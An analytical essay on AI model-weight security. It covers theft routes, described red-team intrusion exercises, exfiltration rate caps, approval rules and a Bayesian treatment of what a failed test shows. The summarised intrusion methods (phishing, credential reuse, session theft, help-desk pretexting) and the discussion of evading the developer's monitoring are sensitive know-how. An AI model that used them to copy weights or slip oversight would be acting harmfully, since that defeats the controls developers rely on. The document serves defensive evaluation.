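# What a failed red-team intrusion attempt shows about the security of AI model weights

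## Model weights and the tests meant to protect them

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company that built it, which makes them an obvious target for theft. To find out whether a thief could get them, developers pay skilled attackers, either an outside firm or their own staff, to try to break in. This is a red-team exercise, an authorised simulated attack that pursues a stated objective, usually without the defenders' knowledge.

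When a red team fails, the developer can truthfully say that skilled people tried to reach the weights and could not. It is harder to judge how much this should raise confidence that a real thief would also fail, because that depends on details that a one-line announcement leaves out.

(People in AI also use "red teaming" for a different activity, in which testers write prompts to coax a model into harmful answers. That tests the model's behaviour. An intrusion exercise tests the company: its laptops, servers, staff and suppliers.)

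### What a thief gets

The US research institute RAND (2024) put protecting weights ahead of protecting a developer's code, data and designs because the weights hold the result of all the spending on a model. Building a leading model from scratch requires training data, algorithmic improvements and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can skip all of that. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

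A thief who runs a stolen copy on outside machines also escapes the developer's supervision. Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are measures the company applies while running it, such as monitoring how customers use it, filtering some requests and closing accounts. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the loss of this monitoring as its central worry about theft. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because a thief can train it further, and Anthropic concedes that this would probably remove the refusals easily.

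The developer cannot take back a stolen copy. The original file stays where it was, so the victim may not notice the theft, and the thief can pass on any number of further copies. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the news reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies. In the second, the criminals came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the firm's development machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data they accessed. Fireworks could revoke the stolen passwords and keys, but not any weights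 the criminals had copied.

Keeping the weights offline is also impractical, because customers use these models over the internet at all hours. The weights have to sit on machines that outsiders can reach, at least indirectly.

### How a theft would proceed

To steal model weights, an outsider has to start with no access and copy out terabytes of data. RAND lists 38 methods that could help, in nine categories ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and an attacker would normally combine several. Anthropic divides the attack into three stages: gaining an initial foothold, moving through the network while gaining higher permissions, and acquiring and exfiltrating the weights. Exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission.

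The early stages of an intrusion look much the same whatever the target. In 2023 CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, ran an unannounced exercise against a large federal organisation and later published an account of it. The team first needed a foothold, meaning control of any one machine inside the network, and it got two. One was an unpatched web server, which gave the team months of access to one part of the network but no way from there into the Windows part. The other was a workstation whose user had triggered a phishing payload.

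From the workstation, the team searched shared folders and found a file of readable passwords left over from a former employee. Two of the accounts had administrator rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. The team found credentials on each new machine and used them to get into more machines. Eventually it reached a server that the network's top administrators used, waited for one of them to log in, and stole the session. This gave the team full administrative control of the organisation's central system of accounts and computers, which is known as domain compromise. The defenders noticed nothing during this phase, which lasted about five months.

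The organisation's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection, so control of the domain was enough to reach them. At an AI developer, reaching the weights ought to require a further attack. Anthropic's report describes a rule under which any employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. An intruder with one administrator's account would still have to fool or compromise that second person, or find a flaw in the system that enforces the rule. The intruder might also try to bypass the rule. RAND's list includes less secure copies of sensitive data, and a copy of the weights forgotten on a test server would be as useful to the intruder as the guarded one.

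An attacker who reaches the weights must then copy them out. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes, so this can take a long time. During the CISA exercise, a bug in one of the red team's tools sent out 8 gigabytes in one afternoon; at that rate, one terabyte would take 125 afternoons. Anthropic has begun to use the size of the weights as a defence by capping the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold them. In 2025 it called the caps preliminary and said it expected them, over time, to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even for an attacker already deep inside its systems. But size protects the weights only if someone measures the traffic, and the federal organisation's tools did not flag the 8 gigabytes as unusual.

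A real theft does not have to go through every stage. An employee with legitimate access to the weights starts near the last stage, and so does an outsider who bribes such an employee.

### How a red-team exercise runs

The fullest public template for these exercises is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out how large banks, exchanges and insurers must run them. It does not cover AI developers, but it sets rules for most of the decisions that anyone commissioning an exercise has to make.

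The first is the objective, which is what the team must reach or take for the attempt to count as a success. The regulation calls objectives "flags" and requires the firm to draft them for each system before testing starts. For an AI developer, the natural flag is to get a copy of the weights out of the company or, more cautiously, a harmless file of the same size, stored in the same place under the same protection. A developer could also choose a flag that is easier to test, such as access to an administrator's account, but the result would be only indirect evidence of how secure the weights are.

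The starting position matters nearly as much. A team may begin outside the network with only public information, or the organisation may give it a foothold inside, an arrangement known as assumed breach. The team may also receive documents. RAND's recommendations for a well-defended AI developer include an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, which is more than most thieves would start with. The European rules also let the organisers help testers who get stuck partway through by giving them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them carry on from the next step.

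Very few people know about the test, which a small control team inside the firm manages. The ordinary defenders do not hear about it until it is over, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual and distort the result. Specialists spend about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. The control team's leader then picks at least three scenarios, and the testers write a plan that names the attacker they will imitate, the flags, and the techniques they may and may not use.

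The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to the organisers. The control team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or disrupt critical services; otherwise the testers and organisers agree when to end it. Within four weeks of the end, the testers must deliver a report that lists the flags they reached and did not reach, the routes that worked and failed, and any leg-ups they received. Later, the testers and defenders review the whole operation together.

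CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a messier case, a three-month exercise at an American critical infrastructure organisation. The red team began with no inside knowledge. A few insiders, the "trusted agents", knew of the test and supplied the targets. The team sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people, one of whom ran two malicious files, but a security control that the team had not known about stopped both. The team then got in through an opening that an earlier security assessment had left on a web server, and about two weeks later it controlled the Windows domain. Meanwhile, CISA had reported the web server's flaw to the organisation, whose defenders investigated and over several weeks reduced the team's access to four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders should only watch, so that the exercise could continue. The team reached many of its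 targets but never found a path to the internal network that held the organisation's operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes.

If that one network had been the exercise's only objective, the same three months of work would have been reported as a failure, even though the team controlled nearly every Windows machine in the organisation. If the rules had ended the test once the defenders were forcing the team out, the team would also have reached fewer of its other targets.

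AI developers have no agreed specification of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among all their proposals. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells such tests, so the ranking deserves somewhat less weight. Still, such a high ranking suggests that nobody had already written these specifications.

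Developers also use other tests, and public statements often list them all together.

- A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems, often a single system in isolation, and it need not try to carry an attack through to the end.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report, so the organisation does not control who looks, or how hard.
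- A compliance audit checks whether an organisation has the controls that a standard such as ISO 27001 requires, and the auditor does not have to attack anything.

Each can reveal problems that a red team would miss, but none involves an attempt to get all the way from outside the developer's systems to the weights.

### What a clean report may be taken to mean

A test report is called clean if the team did not reach its objective. The term is slightly too favourable, because the same report may list dozens of serious flaws and the team may have come close. CISA (2023) describes an exercise in which its team moved across several of an organisation's sites and reached systems adjacent to the most sensitive ones. A clean report also doesn't imply that the defenders noticed anything, since the team may simply have run out of time.

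If a developer announces that an expert team spent 12 weeks trying to steal its weights and failed, readers could draw at least four different conclusions from the announcement.

1. **This team failed.** These people, with this starting position, this much time and these rules, did not reach the objective.
2. **Teams like it would fail.** Another team of similar skill, working under the same conditions, would also come away with nothing.
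3. **Criminals would fail.** A capable criminal group that wanted the weights, and had no rules to obey, could not get them.
4. **A state would fail.** An intelligence service that made the weights a priority could not get them either.

The report establishes the first claim, provided the team was honest and the objective was what the announcement implies. The second goes beyond the evidence, because the team may have overlooked a route that an equally skilled team would have found. The third and fourth concern different attackers, whose money, patience and willingness to bribe or threaten people also differ. The claims are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Defenses that stop a state would presumably stop criminals, but a red team can be more skilled than most criminal groups and still lack options that any of those groups has.

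*Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a guide for people who commission these tests, recommends always asking "Secure from whom and with what knowledge, skills, and tools?" Readers who hear only that the weights withstood an expert attack are left to answer this themselves, and those worried about foreign intelligence services will tend to assume the fourth claim when the exercise has shown only the first. The discussion below considers how far the first claim supports the other three.

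## How a failed attempt changes the probability that the weights are secure

If a skilled red team fails to reach the weights, either it had no way to reach them or it missed one. The failure doesn't show which is true, but it makes the first more probable than it was before the attempt. The size of the increase depends on how likely it already was that the weights were out of the team's reach, and on how often such a team misses a route that exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the two.

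### The rule

The calculation needs a definition of "secure" that a test can provide evidence about, and absolute security doesn't meet that requirement. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can settle interesting questions about what an arbitrary program will do, so nobody should expect a complete list of its flaws. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, likewise concludes that we have to assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. If they are right, the probability that the weights are absolutely secure is practically zero both before and after a test.

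A more useful question is whether a given team could find enough of those flaws, and chain them together, in the time it had. So "secure" here means that the team has no possible route to the weights given its skills, tools, time and starting access, and the rules it must obey. If the weights are secure in this sense, other teams like it would fail too, but a thief with different means might succeed.

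The prior, π, is the probability before the test that no such route exists. The detection chance, d, is the probability that the team finds and completes a route when one exists. Applying the rule then takes three steps.

1. The team succeeds only if a route exists, which has probability 1 − π, and it then finds and completes one, which has probability d. Its chance of success is r = (1 − π)d. Over many comparable tests, r is the base rate, the share in which the team reaches its objective.
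2. In every other case the report is clean, so a clean report has probability 1 − r.
3. A team facing secure weights always returns a clean report, so secure weights account for π of that total. Given a clean report, the probability that the weights are secure is their share of it, π / (1 − r).

A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the weights are secure by 1 / (1 − r), where r is the probability that the red team would succeed if the weights were insecure. If r is 50%, the odds double. If r is 90%, they rise tenfold, and if r is 10%, they rise by only a ninth.

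Equivalently, the posterior odds that the weights are secure are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean report if the weights are secure divided by its probability if they are not. The first probability is 1 and the second is 1 − d, so the ratio is 1 / (1 − d). It is 2 for a team with d = 0.5 and 50 for a team with d = 0.98.

The odds version is safer for anyone who thinks a particular developer is better defended than most organisations. If a reader gives the developer a 50% prior (π) and then multiplies it by ten because the team's success rate (r) elsewhere is 90%, the result is 500%, which is impossible. The team can't have a 90% chance of success against a target that has a 50% chance of being out of its reach, so a reader who raises π for this developer has to lower r as well.

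### Why a high success rate does not settle the matter

When a team with a 90% success rate fails, the probability that the weights are secure rises tenfold, but it may still be small. The success rate r is the product of 1 − π and d, and neither can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.9 for r to be 0.9. This means that the testers find at least nine in ten of the routes that exist, and that at most one target in ten was secure. The multiplier is therefore large only when the prior is small. For example, a prior of 0.5% becomes 5%.

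Suppose that teams reach their objective in 93% of tests. This could happen if the detection chance is 0.98 and 5.1% of organisations are secure, or if the detection chance is 0.94 and only 1.1% are secure. For 10,000 tested organisations, the two cases give the following results.

| | d = 0.98 | d = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure organisations | 510 | 106 |
| Organisations with a route | 9,490 | 9,894 |
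| Team reaches its objective | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Team misses the route | 190 | 594 |
| Clean reports | 700 | 700 |
| Share of clean reports that come from secure organisations | 73% | 15% |

If the testers' ability were four percentage points lower, a clean report would leave security unlikely instead of making it fairly likely. The published results would be the same in both cases, with 9,300 successes and 700 clean reports. Further tests would measure the 93% success rate more precisely, but that rate doesn't show how many of the 700 clean reports came from secure organisations and how many came from testers overlooking a route.

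In algebraic terms, r = (1 − π)d is one equation with two unknowns. Rearranging it gives π = 1 − r/d, and so a posterior of (1 − r/d) / (1 − r). With r at 0.93, this is zero if d is 0.93 and 100% if d is 1, and each extra percentage point of d adds about 14 points. A base rate of 93% is therefore compatible with any posterior at all. (A lower base rate has the same problem, and the clean report is also worth less, because the multiplier shrinks.)

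The average d also hides differences between targets. Suppose it is 0.98 because nine in ten of the organisations with a route have an easy one, which the team always finds, while the rest have only hard ones, which it finds 80% of the time. A developer known to have closed every easy route then has a higher prior probability of being secure, about 35% instead of 5.1%. But its clean report has a likelihood ratio of only 5, instead of 50, so the posterior is 73%, the same as before. Combining the 35% prior with the ratio of 50 would give 96%, but that would count the developer's good defences twice.

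### Nets, fossils and untested cases

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington told a story about a scientist who studies sea life with a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that the net cannot catch. In the text that the University of St Andrews reproduces, the scientist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't fish." Eddington was writing about physics, and the net stood for physicists' senses and instruments.

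*Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, analyzes this kind of fishing using the likelihood ratio as the measure of the strength of evidence. The catch would contain no creatures smaller than the mesh whether or not the sea did, so the ratio is 1 and the catch is no evidence either way. In the notation above, d is zero for these creatures. Similarly, if the rules of an intrusion exercise forbid bribing employees, a clean report doesn't change the probability that bribery would work.

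The definition of "secure" given earlier deliberately excludes attack routes beyond the red team's means. This causes problems only if someone reads the posterior as the probability that nobody can steal the weights.

Usually d is above zero. In Sober's main example, if two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once lived. Failing to find their fossils counts only slightly against shared ancestry, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. If the chance of finding one were 5%, for example, the failure would have a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which would hardly change anyone's view.

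Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, criticises the view that absence counts as evidence when researchers had strongly expected to find something. Researchers who study the distant past usually have no such expectation, but they appeal to absences anyway. Brewer defends the practice because it lets them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions tied to the one in question. Bayes' rule sets no threshold, so finding nothing in a weak search is still slight evidence. It is also sensible for whoever receives a clean red-team report to investigate the assumptions behind it, such as that the team's tools worked, because these are often easier to check than the security of the whole company.

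Böhme also compares security tools to a fishing net and argues that some fish will slip through any net. One of his examples is a hacking contest at which one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Google already had a dedicated red team with a reputation as the best in the world, but that team's chance of detecting flaws in Chrome was still below 1.

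Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at tens of microseconds each. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases, and it may miss whole classes of critical ones.

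Testing can sometimes show that a function has no bugs. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can try every input if the function has a finite set of them. Nobody can list every way into a company, so a failed intrusion attempt can't show that no way in exists.

Still, a red team has an advantage over the tester Dijkstra described, because it looks for the critical cases, as a thief would. Dijkstra's tester feeds the machine a sample of cases, and he complained in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, an essay from the same year, that random sampling finds only the most obvious blunders.

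Dijkstra's remedy was to use knowledge of the machine's internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This is a reason to prefer the kind of exercise RAND recommends, in which an elite team sees the system's design and code. Such a team could establish, for example, that every path to the weights runs through one approval system, and then spend its weeks attacking that system. If the attack failed, we would have evidence about many more routes than the team tried.

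A University of Washington lecture slide calls Dijkstra's observation accurate "but largely immaterial", because testing aims to build confidence. Software researchers have tried to measure that confidence for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign provides if it finds no bugs.

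*STADS* (2018) adapts methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. It treats each new behaviour of the program, such as a path through the code that no earlier input took, as a new species. The Good-Turing estimator then gives the probability that the next input will reveal a new species, which is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs tried. A newly found vulnerability would also be a new species, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability.

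Red teams make far too few attempts for this sort of count. The estimate is also about the next input from the same fuzzer, so it is little evidence about an attacker who generates inputs differently. Similarly, a clean report is much stronger evidence that teams like the one that wrote it would fail than that a state would fail.

### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. French investigators worked out that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried a beacon designed to send out sound under water. Crews on two ships listened for 31 days, until the beacons' batteries were due to run out, and heard nothing.

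The searchers then turned to sonar, which can detect wreckage on the seabed without a beacon. In August 2009 they used it in an area that the listening ships had not covered. That choice was sensible only if hearing no beacon for a month made it much less likely that the wreckage was in the area the ships had covered. A second sonar search also failed in 2010, after concentrating on a rectangle that oceanographers had chosen by tracing bodies and debris backwards along the currents.

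In July 2010 the investigators brought in a group of search analysts. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their work. The analysts represented the possible locations as 75,000 points, each with a prior probability. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is the same rule as for a clean report, applied to thousands of locations.

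What the analysts could conclude from the failed search depended on how likely it was to miss the beacons. They calculated that the ships' sensors had at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, but capped this figure at 90% because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Records of earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, and if one broke, the other probably had too. Combining these estimates, they gave the listening search a 77% chance of detecting a beacon.

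Suppose half the probability had been in the area the ships covered. If two beacons were certain to work and each had an independent 90% chance of being heard, d would be 0.99, and hearing nothing would cut the area's probability from 50% to 1%. Allowing for damage lowers d to 0.77, so the probability falls only to 19%. If both beacons were dead, d would be zero and the probability would stay at 50%.

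Stone and colleagues still doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. A new search in 2011 began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after about a week. It lay in a high-probability part of the second map, inside the area that the listening ships had thoroughly covered. Investigators recovered one beacon, which gave no signal even when they connected it to a fully charged battery. The statistician A. H. Welsh notes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the original searchers had not realised the beacons were dead.

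(The beacons don't explain the whole delay. The analysts blame the lack of a Bayesian approach in planning the 2010 search for up to a year of it, and the oceanographers' rectangle rested on uncertain estimates of the currents.)

In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), lead author Stone says the analysts should have calculated one joint distribution for the wreck's location and the state of the beacons, instead of providing two separate maps. Hearing no signal would then have lowered the probability that the wreck was in the searched area and, in the same calculation, raised the probability that the beacons were broken.

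A clean report should be treated the same way. In the earlier case, d was 0.98 and the posterior probability that the weights were secure was 73%. Now suppose there was also a one-in-ten chance that the exercise was hollow, meaning that it could not have succeeded whatever the state of the defences, perhaps because someone had tipped off the staff. The probability of a clean report rises from 7% to 16%, and the posterior falls from 73% to 31%. A clean report also raises the probability that the exercise was hollow from 10% to 61%. So when a team that nearly always succeeds fails to get in, a flawed test may be the first explanation to consider.

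The analysts had done something similar for the first days after the crash, when aircraft and ships searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris. Under their model, a failure that long was improbable. They concluded that something they did not know about might have gone wrong, and assigned a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for most of that time.

### Whether any observation can support a claim of security

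So far we have treated "the weights are secure" as a claim that evidence can make more or less probable. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a reason to be cautious about this. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack that defeats it may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it, because that claim has no time limit.

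Herley concludes from this that claims about which security measures are necessary are unfalsifiable. To refute "anything without this control is insecure", someone would have to show that a system without the control is secure, and no observation can show that. By contrast, one successful attack refutes a claim that a set of defences is sufficient. Herley thinks security advice accumulates as a result, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one.

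An intrusion exercise holds up fairly well under this argument. The exercise is a serious attempt to refute a time-limited claim of sufficiency: these defences are enough to stop a team of this kind, in 12 weeks, under these rules. A clean report means the claim survived, but the report does not show that any one defence was necessary. If a developer requires a second person to approve access to the weights, for example, the team might have failed just as completely without that rule.

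A failed attempt supports vaguer claims much less. Herley points out that a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" can be interpreted so broadly that nobody could show it had been met. Slides from Carleton University (2018) recommend naming the specific attacks that a defence is claimed to stop. If a developer says only that its weights are "secure against sophisticated adversaries", the exercise could hardly have contradicted that claim.

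Evidence can shift a probability without proving anything, and Herley's logic does not rule this out. If d is above zero and the prior is neither 0 nor 1, a clean report raises the probability of security, but it makes security certain only if d is exactly 1. Herley describes probabilistic approaches as very useful in practice, provided that they assume realistic limits on attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs.

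*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) also makes a broader philosophical case for relaxing the demand for falsification. It describes a scientific practice in which researchers make structured observations and evaluate their explanations by many methods. It argues that many complaints that security cannot be a science presume the views of the logical empiricists, which later philosophers have largely modified or rejected.

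I think the reply succeeds against the idea that a clean report can't be evidence.

 

The difficulty that Herley identified also applies to measuring d, however. A team's successes are easy to count, but its misses become known only when somebody else finds the route. Until someone uses that route, the organisation looks the same as a secure one, so estimates of d will tend to be too high.

Suppose an investigator follows up the 700 organisations with clean reports in the earlier example and learns that later intruders got into 190 of them by routes the team could have used. The investigator would naturally count the other 510 as secure and put d at 0.98. If d is really 0.94, then 404 of those 510 have a route that nobody has used yet, and only 106 are secure.

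## How often skilled red teams reach their objectives

The value of a clean report depends partly on the base rate, r. Security companies publish success rates ranging from 7% to 100%, and all of them may be accurate, because the testers started from different points, defined success differently and attacked different kinds of organisations. Anyone who uses one of these rates without checking those details could be wrong by a factor of ten.

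### What commercial testers report

*Under the Hoodie* (2018), the security company Rapid7's survey of its own testers, covers 268 engagements between September 2017 and June 2018. The testers gained site-wide administrative control, which nearly always means domain compromise, in 74 of them (28%).

That 28% average combines very different tests. Testers who started with a connection to the client's internal network took full control in 57 of 85 tests (67%), while those who started from the internet did so in 11 of 157 (7%). Another nine tests combined internal and external elements, and six succeeded. The other 17 engagements were jobs such as code audits, and none ended in control of a network. The average therefore depends partly on which tests customers ordered. If half the tests had been internal and half external, it would have been 37% at the same success rates.

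The gap between 7% and 67% is good evidence that the starting position matters, because the same company measured both rates over the same months, using the same definition. But clients chose which kind of test to buy, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

One of Rapid7's cases, at a utility company, shows what a tester can do from inside the network. Some Windows computers that can't find a server by name will ask every machine on the local network where it is. The tester sent false answers to these requests, and one user's computer tried to log in to his machine. He couldn't crack the password, but he relayed the login attempt to the only Windows server he found that didn't check for this kind of forgery. From that server he took a scrambled administrator password, which nearly half the machines in the test accepted without his having to unscramble it. From those machines he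 got a domain administrator's login. The attack worked even though most of the client's users had smart cards and long random passwords. A tester on the internet could not have begun this way, because the requests go only to the local network.

The next survey, Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019), covers 180 engagements between September 2018 and May 2019. It includes an easier objective for external testers, getting into the internal network at all, which they achieved 21% of the time. In internal tests, Rapid7's testers gained domain administrator access or its equivalent in about 76% of cases and collected "sensitive information" in 87%.

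Multiplying 21% by 76% suggests that a tester would get from the internet to domain control about 16% of the time. This rough estimate would be too low if companies that are easy to enter are also weaker inside. It would be too high as a forecast of what external testers report if many of them stop once they have shown a way in. The directly measured figure from the year before was 7%.

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, reports much higher rates. Its *Pentesting results for 2023* covers 28 projects at large Russian companies. The testers got from the internet into the internal network in all but one of the external tests (96%). They took control of the domain in every internal test, once in six and a half hours and otherwise in one to seven days. The company's *Corporate infrastructure* reports that in 2019 its testers took full control in all 23 internal projects and needed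 at most five days.

| Source and period | Tests | Starting position | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 2017–18 | 157 | Internet | Full administrative control | 7% |
| Rapid7, 2017–18 | 85 | Internal network | Full administrative control | 67% |
| Rapid7, 2017–18 | 268 | All types | Full administrative control | 28% |
| Rapid7, 2018–19 | Part of 180 | Internet | Reaching the internal network | 21% |
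| Rapid7, 2018–19 | Part of 180 | Internal network | Domain administrator access or equivalent | 76% |
| Rapid7, 2018–19 | Part of 180 | Internal network | Any "sensitive information" | 87% |
| Positive Technologies, 2019 | 23 | Internal network | Full control of infrastructure | 100% |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | Part of 28 | Internet | Reaching the internal network | 96% |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | Part of 28 | Internal network | Domain control | 100% |
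| Positive Technologies, 2023 | 28 | Either | Access to important confidential information | 64% |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | About 7 clients | Either | Harmful events that the client had named | 90% of events |

All of these figures are vendors' reports on their own clients, and they come almost entirely from penetration tests. Rapid7's later survey covered 206 engagements from June 2019 to June 2020. Only six were red-team simulations, which Rapid7 warned were too few to support statistical findings.

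These success rates are uncertain because the samples are small. With 57 successes in 85 tests, the true rate for tests of that kind could easily be anywhere from about 57% to 76%. The uncertainty matters more when the rate is very high. At a rate of 67%, a clean report multiplies the odds that the target was secure by 3; at 96%, it multiplies them by 25. But the testers failed at only one Russian company in the sample behind the 96%. If they had failed at one more, the multiplier would have been about half as large.

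A success rate of 100% gives no multiplier, because a team that always succeeds never produces a clean report. But 23 successes in 23 tests don't show that a team always succeeds. A team with an 88% success rate would succeed in all 23 about one time in twenty.

### Why 21% and 96% can both be right

Rapid7's 21% and Positive Technologies' 96% both measure how often testers got from the internet to the internal network, but the tests differed in their clients, rules, time allowed and purpose.

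The Russian companies were generally easy targets. Positive Technologies found critical vulnerabilities caused by outdated software in 70% of its external tests and judged that a low-skilled attacker could have got into 63% of the companies. In Rapid7's external tests, the most common findings were weaknesses that leak information, such as outdated encryption, and testers could rarely use these to get inside.

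More than 70% of the web applications Rapid7 tested ran outside the client's own data centre, usually with a cloud provider such as Amazon. A tester who takes over one of these applications may find no connection to the client's internal network. Rapid7 counts this as not getting inside, but points out that an attacker might not care, because the breach could still expose every customer's password. If a company keeps its most valuable data in the cloud, the 21% is a poor guide to how often a tester could reach it.

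The rules also differed. Positive Technologies included only projects in which the client set broad boundaries and placed no significant restrictions on the testers. Rapid7's 2019 survey treated social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as a separate type of engagement, so its external rate probably leaves out many intrusions that would have started with a phishing email or a phone call.

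A red-team case in Rapid7's 2018 report shows how much a team's success can depend on one permitted method. Two testers guessed the passwords to several employees' accounts, but a second login step kept them out of the internal network. They sent phishing emails from those accounts, which also failed. One of them then phoned the help desk, pretending to be an employee who was at a funeral and urgently needed to answer an email. After a second call, a help desk worker gave him an account that skipped the second login step. If the client had banned phone calls, the team might well have never got into the internal network.

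The length of the test is another likely cause. Positive Technologies' testers needed ten days on average to get in from the internet. Rapid7's contracts in 2018–19 averaged about 80 hours, or two working weeks, and in the previous survey 71% of engagements lasted one week. If a test ends after a week, an intrusion that would have taken ten days is recorded as a failure. Rapid7 argues that a skilled tester can find most of the critical problems within a week and that returns fall sharply after that. This fits Positive Technologies' internal tests, where testers usually had control within days, better than it fits the external ones.

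The testers may also have had different goals. In external tests, Positive Technologies aims by default to get into the internal network. Rapid7 says its clients want to find the weaknesses they expose to the internet, and a tester can do that well without getting inside.

The published data don't show how much each of these differences contributed. Still, 21% is probably too low a base rate for getting inside if the red team had three months and permission to phone employees, and 96% is probably too high if the target had patched its software and moved its public systems away from its internal network.

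### Domain control and the most protected asset

Most published rates only measure how often testers compromise the domain, because doing so gives access to nearly everything at most organisations. Rapid7 notes that a company could keep sensitive data out of its administrators' reach, but that few do because such a system is extremely difficult to build. In Rapid7's 2019 data, testers who became domain administrators usually found sensitive data as well.

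Rapid7's testers found sensitive information in 87% of internal tests and gained domain control in 76%. This is weak evidence that testers reach an organisation's most valuable asset at least as often as they take its domain, because "sensitive information" is a loose category. Testers can often find something that qualifies, such as a folder of personnel records, without controlling the domain.

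Positive Technologies' results point the other way. Its testers took control of the domain in every internal test but could reach important confidential information in only 64% of projects. Even that category is fairly broad, since it includes employees' correspondence as well as intellectual property. However, the 64% covers all 28 projects, including some in which the testers worked only from outside and may never have looked for confidential files. The gap between 100% and 64% therefore probably exaggerates how much harder the information was to reach than the domain.

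The measure closest to a red team's objective comes from the quarter of Positive Technologies' clients that set their own goals by naming events they considered intolerable. The testers confirmed that 90% of these events could happen. But this covers only seven of the 28 projects, and the clients may have named events that were much easier to cause than the theft of a closely guarded file. The testers often didn't need full control of the infrastructure to show that an intolerable event was possible.

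Positive Technologies' testers failed to reach the internal network at only one company, which is why their success rate was 96% rather than 100%. There they got only as far as the buffer zone between the network and the internet. But they also found that an attacker could get into a database with the personal data of more than 460,000 people, so the test would have counted as a success if the database had been its objective.

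For an asset with its own defences, the lower figure of 64% is the safer estimate, and even that may be too high. The team reached the organisation's most sensitive systems in only one of the three CISA exercises described earlier.

A failed attempt looks like stronger evidence of security than it is when it is judged by the success rate for a different objective. Suppose a red team gains control of the domain in 76% of tests, and in half of those goes on to reach a separately guarded asset. Its success rate for the asset is 38%, so a failure to reach it multiplies the odds that the asset was secure by 1.6. Using the 76% rate for domain control would multiply those odds by more than 4.

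### What governments report

Government testers have no products to sell, but their published findings are harder to turn into a success rate. The largest body of evidence comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that sends military red teams against American forces during exercises. It supported 54 cyber assessment events in fiscal year 2018. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes the results for fiscal year 2023, when the office assessed nine combatant commands and four armed services.

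The pattern resembles Rapid7's. The outer defences worked at most of these organisations, and they had improved at several commands, so defenders stopped more red teams before they reached their objectives. But teams that got through were "generally successful". DOT&E writes a classified report on each command and service, which may contain the detailed results.

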